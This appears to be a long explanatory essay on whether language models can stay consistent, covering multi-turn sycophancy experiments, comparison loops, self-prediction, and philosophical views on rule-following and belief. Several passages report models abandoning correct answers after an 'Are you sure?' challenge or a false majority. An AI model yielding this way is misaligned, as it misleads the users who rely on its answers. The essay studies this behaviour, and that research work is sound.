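Li, Krishnan and Padman scored models in a way that gives early rounds more weight. Each right answer in round i adds γⁱ points, where γ is less than one half, so a mistake in one round loses more points than all the later rounds combined can add. All of the nine models except Claude 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that reasoning models, and larger models generally, yielded less than others from the same family.

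GPT-5.2 was steady here, but Saadat and Nemzer found that it lost over half its right answers after a single "Are you sure?" In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), it lost 4 of 20 right answers after the same follow-up, though that sample is small. The experiments used different questions and may have used different reasoning settings, so a model's firmness in one may not carry over to another.

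Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every reasoning model. Claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. "Most people disagree with this" worked especially well on Claude 4.5.

### Telling the model whom to expect, or to judge for itself

An operator can try to make a model stick to its answers through the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with system prompts that described the user as either friendly or sceptical and likely to challenge answers often. GPT-4o got 78% of the questions right at first. Over eight rounds of challenges, its accuracy averaged 71% with the sceptical description, the same as with no description, and 64% with the friendly one.

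The warning about a sceptical user therefore didn't help, and the friendly description did harm. Neither prompt directly instructed the model to keep its answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether that would work. It also tracked only answers that were right at first, so it can't show whether a prompt stops the model from correcting wrong ones. *PARROT* (2025) notes that system prompts sometimes made models slightly more sycophantic in another test, Syco-bench.

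*Firm or Fickle?* also tried writing a confidence score, calculated from token probabilities, beside each of GPT-4o's earlier answers. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 75%. The method did not help the newer reasoning models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested. GPT-5.1 averaged 98.5% without scores, which left little room for improvement, but it did no better with scores based on its answers (98.3%) than with random numbers in their place (98.9%).

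*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a direct instruction to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. The user stated the belief along with the question, before the model had given any answer. The test had 12,165 yes-or-no questions, to which a model could also answer "Uncertain". The table gives the share of correct answers with reasoning switched on.

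| Model | No belief stated | User wrong: without → with instruction | User right: without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 61.3% | 56.1% → 63.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.7% | 54.8% → 51.6% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 62.8% | 63.0% → 58.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

The instruction worked for Qwen. Without it, Qwen's accuracy was 15 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong. The instruction cut that gap to 1 point, and accuracy was slightly higher than when the user stated no belief. The instruction lowered accuracy when the user was right, but that isn't a fault here, because every question appeared with both a correct and an incorrect belief, and the user gave no evidence for either.

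The other two models followed the instruction less well. Doubao's gap stayed at about 10 points. DeepSeek's narrowed from 9 to under 6, but it answered "Uncertain" more often and gave fewer right answers whichever side the user took. With reasoning switched off, the instruction lowered accuracy for all three models when the user was right, and raised it only for Qwen when the user was wrong.

Giving models a procedure to follow may work better. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) had models consider both a claim and its opposite before answering, much as Fluri and colleagues did for forecasts. This reduced the effect of the user's framing to nearly zero. A model that gave the same answer to everything would also be unaffected by framing, so the researchers gave Claude Sonnet evidence for or against the claims, and its answers still responded to the evidence. The result is promising, but it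 concerns the wording of a question, not an objection to an earlier answer.

### Does firmness block corrections?

The best evidence on this comes from *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026). The experimenters asked 23 open models to answer questions alone, then asked again after telling each model that several other models all agreed on a different answer. They wrote the other models' replies themselves, giving a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong.

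With no special prompt, the models kept 75% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and accepted 60% of the corrections. Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts that demanded an immediate answer and one that asked for reasoning first. Changes are in percentage points.

| Prompt | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
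| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

All five prompts for an immediate answer made the models less open to correction, including Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid this problem. In it, they instructed the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. But the other models gave no reasons, so a wrong majority looked the same as a correct one.

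Such a prompt can still be useful if most objections are mistaken. Reflection saved about 8 of every 100 right answers that the others wrongly opposed, but it also blocked about 15 of every 100 valid corrections. It therefore improves accuracy only if mistaken objections are at least about twice as common as valid ones. This may be true for a tutor whose students often make mistakes, but probably not for an assistant whose users are specialists.

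Training involves a similar trade-off. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep right answers under pressure, and on one set of fact-checking questions it abandoned them 33 points less often. But it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. Training for both goals often reduced this trade-off but did not always remove it.

On MMLU, asking the models to reason first was the only prompt in Hussain and Nielbo's test that didn't make them worse at either keeping right answers or accepting corrections, although its average gains were too small to be certain. The gains were larger in mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work an answer out. In those subjects, the models kept 7 points more of their right answers and accepted 10 points more of the corrections. Reasoning changed little in subjects that depend on recall. On obscure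 facts and very hard science questions, it had the same effect as the other prompts, making the models hold to their answers more but accept fewer corrections.

This fits what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with arithmetic, where redoing the sum led it to keep right answers and fix wrong ones. For the forecast in Leeds, "Read the weather report again and work out the answer before you decide whether to change it" is therefore probably a better prompt than "Don't change your answer". It gives the model something to rely on besides the user's doubt, but it can help only if the report is in the conversation and the model rereads it correctly.

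## What does a system that generates text need in order to be consistent?

A model may understand an instruction to make its answers agree and still be unable to follow it. Suppose a user gives that instruction in two separate chats, then asks about rain in Leeds in one and about a dry day there in the other. The model could probably spot a contradiction if it saw both answers, but in the second chat it can't see the answer it gave in the first.

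The chats share only the instruction and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so they hold no record of the first answer. Some services save notes from old chats and add them to new ones, but then the contexts are no longer separate.

### Randomness and wording

If a model answers "Yes" with probability p and "No" otherwise, two independent draws agree with probability

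p² + (1 − p)².

When p is 0.9, two chats agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model that strongly favours "Yes" therefore gives contradictory answers in nearly one in five pairs of chats. The chance that ten chats all agree is only about 35%.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small variations can remain. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a service often processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one ranks first. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's reply to a fixed prompt changed from the 58th token onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Batches of 32 and 128 gave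 the original reply. More precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the problem, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

No amount of precision removes the effect of wording. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.55 for one wording of a question and 0.45 for another. With sampling, the two answers agree about half the time. With greedy decoding they never agree, because it always produces "Yes" for the first wording and "No" for the second. In the test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and greedy decoding would repeat those contradictions.

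### Why many answers are harder than two

Contradictions become harder to avoid as the number of related answers grows. Suppose someone asks a model which of two historical figures was born first, for every pair in a group of four. There are six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of those sets are consistent, one for each possible order of birth.

| People | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit an order | Share |
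|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 1 in 6 × 10³⁸ |

All the other sets contain a loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. Models don't answer at random, so they do far better than the last column suggests, but even a fairly accurate model will produce loops. If it gets each pair wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, any three people form a loop with probability e(1 − e). At an error rate of 10%, that is 9% of all groups of three. Twenty people make 1,140 such groups, so the model would produce about 103 loops on average.

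*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on comparisons of this kind. The models had to say which of two people or artistic works came earlier, or where one US city or state lay relative to another. The researchers asked about each pair in both directions, which makes 380 questions for 20 items. They then ordered the items based on the model's answers and counted the answers that contradicted that order.

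Their score divides this count by the number of pairs, not the number of answers, so eight contrary answers out of 380 give 8/190, or 4.2%. A model that answered "before" to every question would score 100%. Here are the scores for five of the models, where lower is better.

| Model | Artistic works | Older figures | Recent figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
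| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

No model was consistent throughout, though GPT-4o was perfectly consistent about the cities. The three strongest models in the table contradicted themselves far less about recent celebrities than about older figures, many of them obscure, so missing knowledge is probably part of the problem. Many models also mishandled the negative numbers that represent western longitudes. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

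Lin and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the answers. One reverses every answer that contradicts the chosen order. The other gives each item a position x on a line and adjusts the positions to reduce a penalty. For each answer that item i comes before item j, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero once i is at least one unit before j. Positions on a line can't form a loop, so any answers read from them are consistent.

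Neither method adds knowledge. When the researchers reversed a few of the true relations between US states, the second method recovered almost all of them. But when they used the first method to repair the models' own answers, GPT-4o's repaired answers produced a recognisable map of the United States, while those of the small Qwen2-7B produced a nearly random scatter.

A model whose comparisons contain no loops may still give a different order the next time someone asks. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a program could shuffle a list at random and base every comparison on the shuffled order. Its comparisons would never contradict each other within a run, but its rankings would differ from run to run. They had three small models decide which of two people had the more urgent need for housing or emergency care. On all four datasets, Llama's comparisons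 contained the fewest loops, but Qwen's final rankings agreed best between runs. Someone choosing a model for such decisions would need to measure both loops and agreement between runs.

### Reading the earlier answer

The most direct way for a model to keep its answers consistent is to read what it has already said. This is why comparison procedures that put related questions in one prompt can work so well. The same requirement applies within a single conversation, where a model can't reread a choice it made but didn't write down.

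In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) show that a model can't reliably stay consistent with a choice that is missing from its input. They use a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. A model may settle on a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. Suppose the visible conversation fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses "a". The correct reply is "yes" if the model chose "jazz" and "no" if it chose "fuzz". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so the probability that it says "yes" is the same whichever word it chose.

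The researchers paused each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fit the clues so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it revealed in the first branch and rejected the rest. The table shows how often each of the four models passed.

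| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and all its past private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14%. They mostly store and retrieve what the conversation contains, so they couldn't retrieve a choice that wasn't in it.

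Private notes don't guarantee success. In a second game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, private notes raised GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 18%.

Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that no model limited to the visible conversation can keep a word secret and always answer consistently. The proof assumes that the word could have been different. A model that chose "jazz" in every game could answer every guess correctly and stay consistent without notes, because its weights would supply the same word each turn.

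### Using the same source or the same rule

Separate answers can also agree because the model derives them from the same information. If it retrieves a birth year for each person and compares the years, its answers about who is older will never form a loop. To answer differently worded questions consistently, it has to identify that they concern the same fact and retrieve the same content each time.

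Lin and colleagues tested something close to this with an invented map. When the prompt gave every object's coordinates, GPT-4o's answers matched the map perfectly. When it gave only each object's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o's error score exceeded 72%. Both prompts gave enough information to work out the whole map, but the second required the model to add up several steps for each comparison. The reasoning model o4-mini had error scores of 0% east–west and about 3% north–south on the second prompt. DeepSeek-V3's error score was above 50% even when the prompt gave the coordinates.

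When several answers are acceptable, a shared source of facts doesn't determine which one to give, so a model also needs a fixed rule for choosing, such as "use the simplest formula" for the sequence 7, 11, 15. The number 1 played this role in the naming game that Ballestero and colleagues ran. The rule must pick the same answer however the options are worded or ordered.

### Predicting the other answer

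A model could also predict what it would say in the other context and answer accordingly. Chen and colleagues call this hypothetical consistency, meaning that a model's prediction of its reply to a prompt should match its actual reply.

They tested this in 2022 and 2023 by having models continue passages from Wikipedia and everyday dialogues. They then showed each model the passage again and asked which of five continuations would be its own. The other four came from three other models and the original text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did about that well. The largest, davinci-003, was right 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on the dialogues. The test was easier than prediction in one respect, because the right answer was on the list.

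Some questions require a model to anticipate how it would answer a smaller question within them. To give the running time of the best film of 2022, it must first choose a film. A model is compositionally consistent if its final answer stays the same when someone replaces part of the question with the model's own answer to that part. Chen and colleagues tested this with sums such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). If a model said that 2 × 3 was 6, they asked it for 6 + (6 / 2) and checked whether the two totals matched.

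GPT-4 and davinci-003 were the most consistent models, but both passed less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on translating questions about US geography into database queries. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model got the part of the sum right but gave different totals for the two versions of the sum. The sums could contain several layers of brackets and numbers up to 999, and the models had to answer without writing out steps. A current model that shows its working would probably do much better.

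Training can improve self-prediction. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on records of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions. The improvement didn't extend to longer replies or to coordinating with copies of the same model.

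Newer models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), adding a misleading sentence to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know anything specific about themselves. It measured behaviour such as giving up right answers under pressure in 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model to predict how often it would behave that way in different situations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. When the same models were asked about "capable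 AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so they seemed to be describing how AI systems usually behave.

Other experiments do find an advantage for self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally predicted their own replies better than other models could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of its answer is a better guide to its behaviour than another model's explanation. One reason may be that a model is more similar to itself than any other model is, a possibility that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses.

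Consistency depends on how often a model's predictions about itself are right, regardless of whether they come from special access to its own workings or from general knowledge about AI. That rate is often not very high. When the models in Naphade and colleagues' study had to name a particular word in a reply they had not yet written, the best was right 60% of the time.

A model that can run a copy of itself can read what it would have answered to a different prompt instead of predicting it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. Including those details moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 on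 a log-odds scale. Asking the model what it would have decided without them widened the difference to 9.24. Showing it the answer from a copy that had never seen the details brought the difference below 3.85.

A model that perfectly predicts its own answers in other contexts can still be inconsistent. Suppose that after 7, 11, 15, a model would normally continue with 15 in one context and give the rule "add 4" in another. If in each context it predicts its normal answer in the other and switches to match, it will answer 19 in the first and give a rule that produces 15 in the second, so the two answers will still disagree. The instruction would also have to specify which answer should change, for example by telling the model to choose the rule first and derive the number from it.

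### Checking a large body of statements

A service could instead store everything a model has said and check each new answer against it. This is easy for some kinds of statement. For example, a program can quickly tell whether a set of even thousands of comparisons contains a loop.

Checking consistency is hard in general. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. If they concern 300 basic facts, each either true or false, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good programs rule out most combinations without trying them, but the problem, known as satisfiability, is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also lead to quick methods for many other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can check consistency in every case if the statements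 use "all" and "some" without any limit on the number of things they describe.

Repairing a contradiction can be hard even when finding one is easy. Lin and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of comparisons to remove to eliminate all loops is also NP-complete. They used an approximation, so their scores may be higher than the true inconsistency. But NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the worst cases, and small cases can be easy. For 20 items, a program can find the exact answer by working through about a million subsets.

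Given these results, nobody can guarantee finding every contradiction in an arbitrarily large collection of statements within a reasonable time. The results don't explain why a model contradicts itself about rain in Leeds, because those questions involve only a handful of possibilities. Lin and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that predicting one token after another may itself make full consistency difficult. GPT-4o's perfect score on the cities shows that a model that works this way can still produce hundreds of answers without a conflict.

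A system can also avoid contradictions without searching for them, by starting with one state of affairs and reading every answer from it. This is easier than finding a state of affairs that fits a long list of arbitrary statements. A model that used one birth year for each person could compare a thousand people by age without creating a loop, provided that it retrieved the same year every time.

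## Must a system grasp the concept of consistency in order to be consistent?

A program that compares people's ages using a single list of birth years avoids contradictions, although nothing in it represents the idea of a contradiction. The same is true of the baseline of Elazar and colleagues that always gives the same answer. Consistency on a fixed set of questions therefore doesn't require a concept of consistency. But the instruction "be consistent" applies to any subject and any wording, including those the system's builders didn't anticipate. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system could obey it without grasping what it means.

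### Two views

According to the recognition view, a system obeys an instruction to be consistent only if it can tell what would count as a contradiction and corrects its answers for that reason. Suppose a model forecasts heavy rain in Leeds all day Saturday, and the user then asks whether that day's cricket match in the city will finish on time. Answering "yes" would conflict with the forecast, but neither statement contains the word "not", and they conflict only because rain stops cricket. Almost any two statements can conflict given the right background facts, so no list of forms to avoid could cover every case. The system has to work out that the two statements can't both be true.

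The reason for a correction matters too. A model that withdraws "Yes" because the user sounds annoyed ends up with consistent answers, but on the recognition view this consistency is luck, because the model would have withdrawn a well-founded answer just as readily.

According to the pattern view, reliable habits of answering are enough for consistency, and may be all that understanding amounts to. A child can object that a parent said one thing and then the opposite long before learning the word "contradiction". Teachers judge whether a student understands the idea by checking whether she avoids contradictions in subjects the class hasn't covered, fixes them when someone points them out, and explains why two claims clash. On the pattern view, a model that did all of this about cricket, tax law and any other subject would not be missing any further understanding.

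If grasping the concept of consistency is a matter of having certain habits, those habits have to be broad. Someone who defends this view can agree that a model which only keeps "rain" and "no rain" apart doesn't understand consistency. The disagreement is over whether a broad enough set of habits is itself a grasp of the concept or only good evidence of one.

### Following a rule and merely fitting it

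A driver whose car stalls at a red light has done what the law requires without obeying it. Ludwig Wittgenstein explored this difference between conforming to a rule and following it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and in 1982 Saul Kripke turned his remarks into a sceptical argument about addition.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may always have meant "quus", where

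x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits both rules, so your past sums can't show that you meant plus and should now answer 125 instead of 5. Stating the rule in words doesn't help, because the sceptic can also ask what you meant by those words.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to language models. A model learns from a finite amount of text, which corresponds to the past sums, so success on any finite set of tests doesn't establish which rule the model has learned. They discuss rules such as addition, so applying the argument to consistency is an inference, though a small one. Suppose a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite have summed to 1 in every test so far, and no question was longer than 200 words. That record fits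 both the rule "make them sum to 1" and the rule "make them sum to 1 unless the question is longer than 200 words".

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell from a right answer whether a model used the rule. They gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit, asked them to write out the state after every step, and checked both the steps and the sum. With five-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. For the other 66, the model either reached the sum some other way or followed the procedure but recorded it incorrectly.

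Accuracy also fell as the numbers grew. People make mistakes in long sums too, and Barman and colleagues accept that a system which has the rule might get gradually worse, but they argue that a sudden collapse counts against a model. By that standard their results are mixed. Qwen3-32B failed on 10% of five-digit sums. If those failures were random slips at a constant rate, it would get about 48% of 35-digit sums right (0.9⁷), and it got 39%. The same calculation predicts about 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which got 82% right at five digits, but it got no 35-digit sums right.

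Kripke's argument applies to people as well as machines, since it starts with a person. He answered that 125 is correct because a community of speakers accepts it and corrects anyone who says 5. Barman and colleagues argue that people differ from models here, because a speaker is continually corrected by others, while a model in a test is only checked against a fixed record of past judgements.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds a strong form of the recognition view on this idea. Fenoglio follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as a commitment. Someone who tells a friend that it will rain becomes responsible for defending that claim, and can't then say it will stay dry without withdrawing it. The friend keeps track of what was said and can object. A model's output becomes part of this practice, but people do all the tracking and bear all the responsibility.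 Fenoglio therefore holds that the model conforms to rules without following them, and that greater capability wouldn't change this.

Fenoglio adds that no behavioural evidence could settle whether a system follows the rule, because that depends on the system's place in a practice and not on what it can do. This protects the account from counterexamples, but it also means the account yields no predictions about a model's answers. A model could pass every consistency test without following the rule in Fenoglio's sense. Someone deciding whether to put "be consistent" in a prompt needs a version of the recognition view on which lacking the concept affects behaviour.

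Defenders of the pattern view can argue that rules describe behaviour rather than produce it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes this position, saying that "rules are models for consistencies observed in behaviour". In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), artificial agents rewarded for completing a task together developed signals. Their behaviour came to fit a rule that nobody had stated to them, roughly "use this token for my own state". Fenoglio considers a similar case, in which conventions arose among interacting models, and argues that such conventions count as norms only once people judge them. Both sides can draw on Wittgenstein, who thought that people show their grasp of a rule in what they do from case to case, and that following a rule is a shared practice.

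### Why a rule in the prompt isn't enough

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, found a different problem with rules in 1895. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Carroll used an example from geometry. In Leeds it might go like this:

- **A.** If it rains on Saturday, Saturday will not be dry.
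- **B.** It will rain on Saturday.
- **Z.** Saturday will not be dry.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, and asks why it must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as premise C, then asks why it must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles now needs a premise D, and so on without end. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) uses the story to distinguish a rule of inference from a sentence that states it. A reasoner who has only the sentence has another premise, but still needs the rule to move from A and B to Z.

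A prompt can only add sentences to a model's context. Suppose the context contains the model's forecast of rain and a question about a dry day. If the prompt adds "Do not contradict your earlier answers", the model still has to apply that sentence to the other two. Adding "Apply the instruction above" would not help a model that doesn't apply instructions. Neither Carroll nor *Logic, Language, and Calculus* discusses prompts, so applying them here is an inference. Barman and colleagues come closest to testing it, although their argument rests on Kripke. They put the rule for addition in the prompt, and models still failed to carry it out reliably.

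The regress shows that a sentence in the prompt works only through habits the model already has. Such prompts can still help, because training gives models strong habits of acting on instructions. Ahn and Yin's one-sentence reminder of what "incorrect" means did reduce GPT-4's contradictions. But a model that explains consistency fluently may still fail to be consistent. The regress supports the pattern view at least as much as the recognition view, because people also draw conclusions without first working through an endless list of premises, and that looks a lot like a habit.

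### When a contradiction counts as a fault

A timetable that lists two departure times for one train contradicts itself, but nobody would call it irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call things like toasters "arational" because standards of rationality don't apply to them. Those standards do apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is more like the person or the toaster.

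Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on whether the model has beliefs. Storing information isn't enough, since a dictionary does that without believing anything. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, then ask what would make one of those states a belief. To tell, they look at what the state has to do to succeed. A belief is supposed to be true, so if you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, you have made a mistake, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen. Merely imagining that you are the head chef involves no such mistake.

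The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text succeed if they help predict the next token, and a false picture of the world might do that very well. If most of the training text repeated a popular myth, training would favor a state that represented the myth as fact. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if they contain a detailed model of the world.

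Further training can change this. Companies usually train a chatbot with human ratings of its answers, and if the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true. A camera that connects a model to its surroundings could have the same effect. Training text selected for its truth could also do this, but text that merely happened to be true could not, because purpose is what matters on this account. Even on this account, human ratings may not connect a model to the truth closely enough, since raters reward what they believe to be true.

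If a model does have beliefs, they should be coherent, because beliefs aim at truth and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. A pure text predictor doesn't have to meet this standard. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a text predictor learns from internet text, which is full of them, and it should reproduce them to model that text faithfully.

For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Averaging opposites always lowers the average squared error of two conflicting forecasts. Joyce proved more generally that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement that is more accurate whatever happens, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. A system meant to be accurate should therefore be coherent.

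To apply this to a model, they need a measure of how strongly it believes something. They compare the probability that it answers a question with some form of "yes" and the probability that it answers with some form of "no":

credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p)).

Suppose a model asked about rain would assent with probability 0.5, dissent with probability 0.3 and evade the question with probability 0.2. Its credence in rain is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Its credence in no rain ought to be 0.375, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. Hofweber and colleagues leave this gap on purpose, because a believer can fall short of the standard. The measure assumes that answers reveal beliefs, so it would fail for a model that lies.

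They don't extend the argument to changes of belief over time, because updating a belief requires evidence and they can't identify what would count as evidence for a model without perception. This view seems too strict for the models people use now. If a user pastes a newer forecast into the chat, that looks like evidence, and a model that ignores it seems to be making a mistake.

The account doesn't fully support either view of consistency. It holds that standards of coherence apply to a model because of what its training was for, and it never requires the model to have a concept of coherence. But a standard can apply to a model without affecting it. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may have failed to meet the standard or successfully learned from contradictory text, and Hofweber and colleagues think it is hard to tell which with existing models. They propose training models from scratch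 on text with a known amount of contradiction. In related work with partly artificial text, a model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that the standards affect the model, though a pure text predictor would behave the same way.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein make coherence one of four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief at all, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use in producing the model's answers. If a model's answers about rain constantly conflict, Hofweber and colleagues could call its beliefs irrational, while under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions it might have no beliefs about rain. Requiring perfect coherence would mean that people have no beliefs either, so the condition is plausible only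 if it allows some contradictions.

### Can text teach what a contradiction is?

Some researchers doubt that a model's internal states represent the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them well enough for small talk by noticing which messages tend to follow which. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

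Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the other side in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. To know what a postage stamp is, for example, a person has to know about letters, payment and post offices, which they can't learn just by looking at a stamp. On their account, whether a model has concepts depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so the kind of data it learned from isn't enough to rule them out.

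This dispute matters less for consistency than for truth. That "dry" excludes "rain" is a relation between two words that shows in how people use them. If text can teach any part of meaning, it should be able to teach this part, and even the octopus could learn never to send "it's pouring" and "it's bone dry" in the same minute. It would have more trouble learning that rain conflicts with playing cricket if the islanders had never mentioned the two together. Bender and Koller's argument also applies poorly to many current chatbots, because it concerns systems that learn from form alone, and these chatbots also learn from pictures and human ratings.

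### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

People who agree to argue for a position they don't hold tend to move towards it, especially if they feel they had a choice. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they have just done doesn't match what they believe. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the model showed it, it would tend towards consistency without being asked to.

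They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about statistics. In the same chat, the model then rated Putin on four seven-point questions. The prompt told it not to base the ratings on the essay and to give its "true perceptions". In the larger of their two experiments, with 150 chats per condition, some prompts demanded a particular kind of essay, while others told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings, in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

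| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 | 2.32 |

When the model had no choice, the gap was about three quarters as large as when it had one. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may simply reflect how language models work, since favourable text in the context makes more favourable text probable. They argue that the extra shift needs another explanation, because carry-over of tone shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. More persuasive essays don't seem to explain it either, since the effect of choice hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and positivity. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that essays about the presidents of China and Egypt confirmed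 the result.

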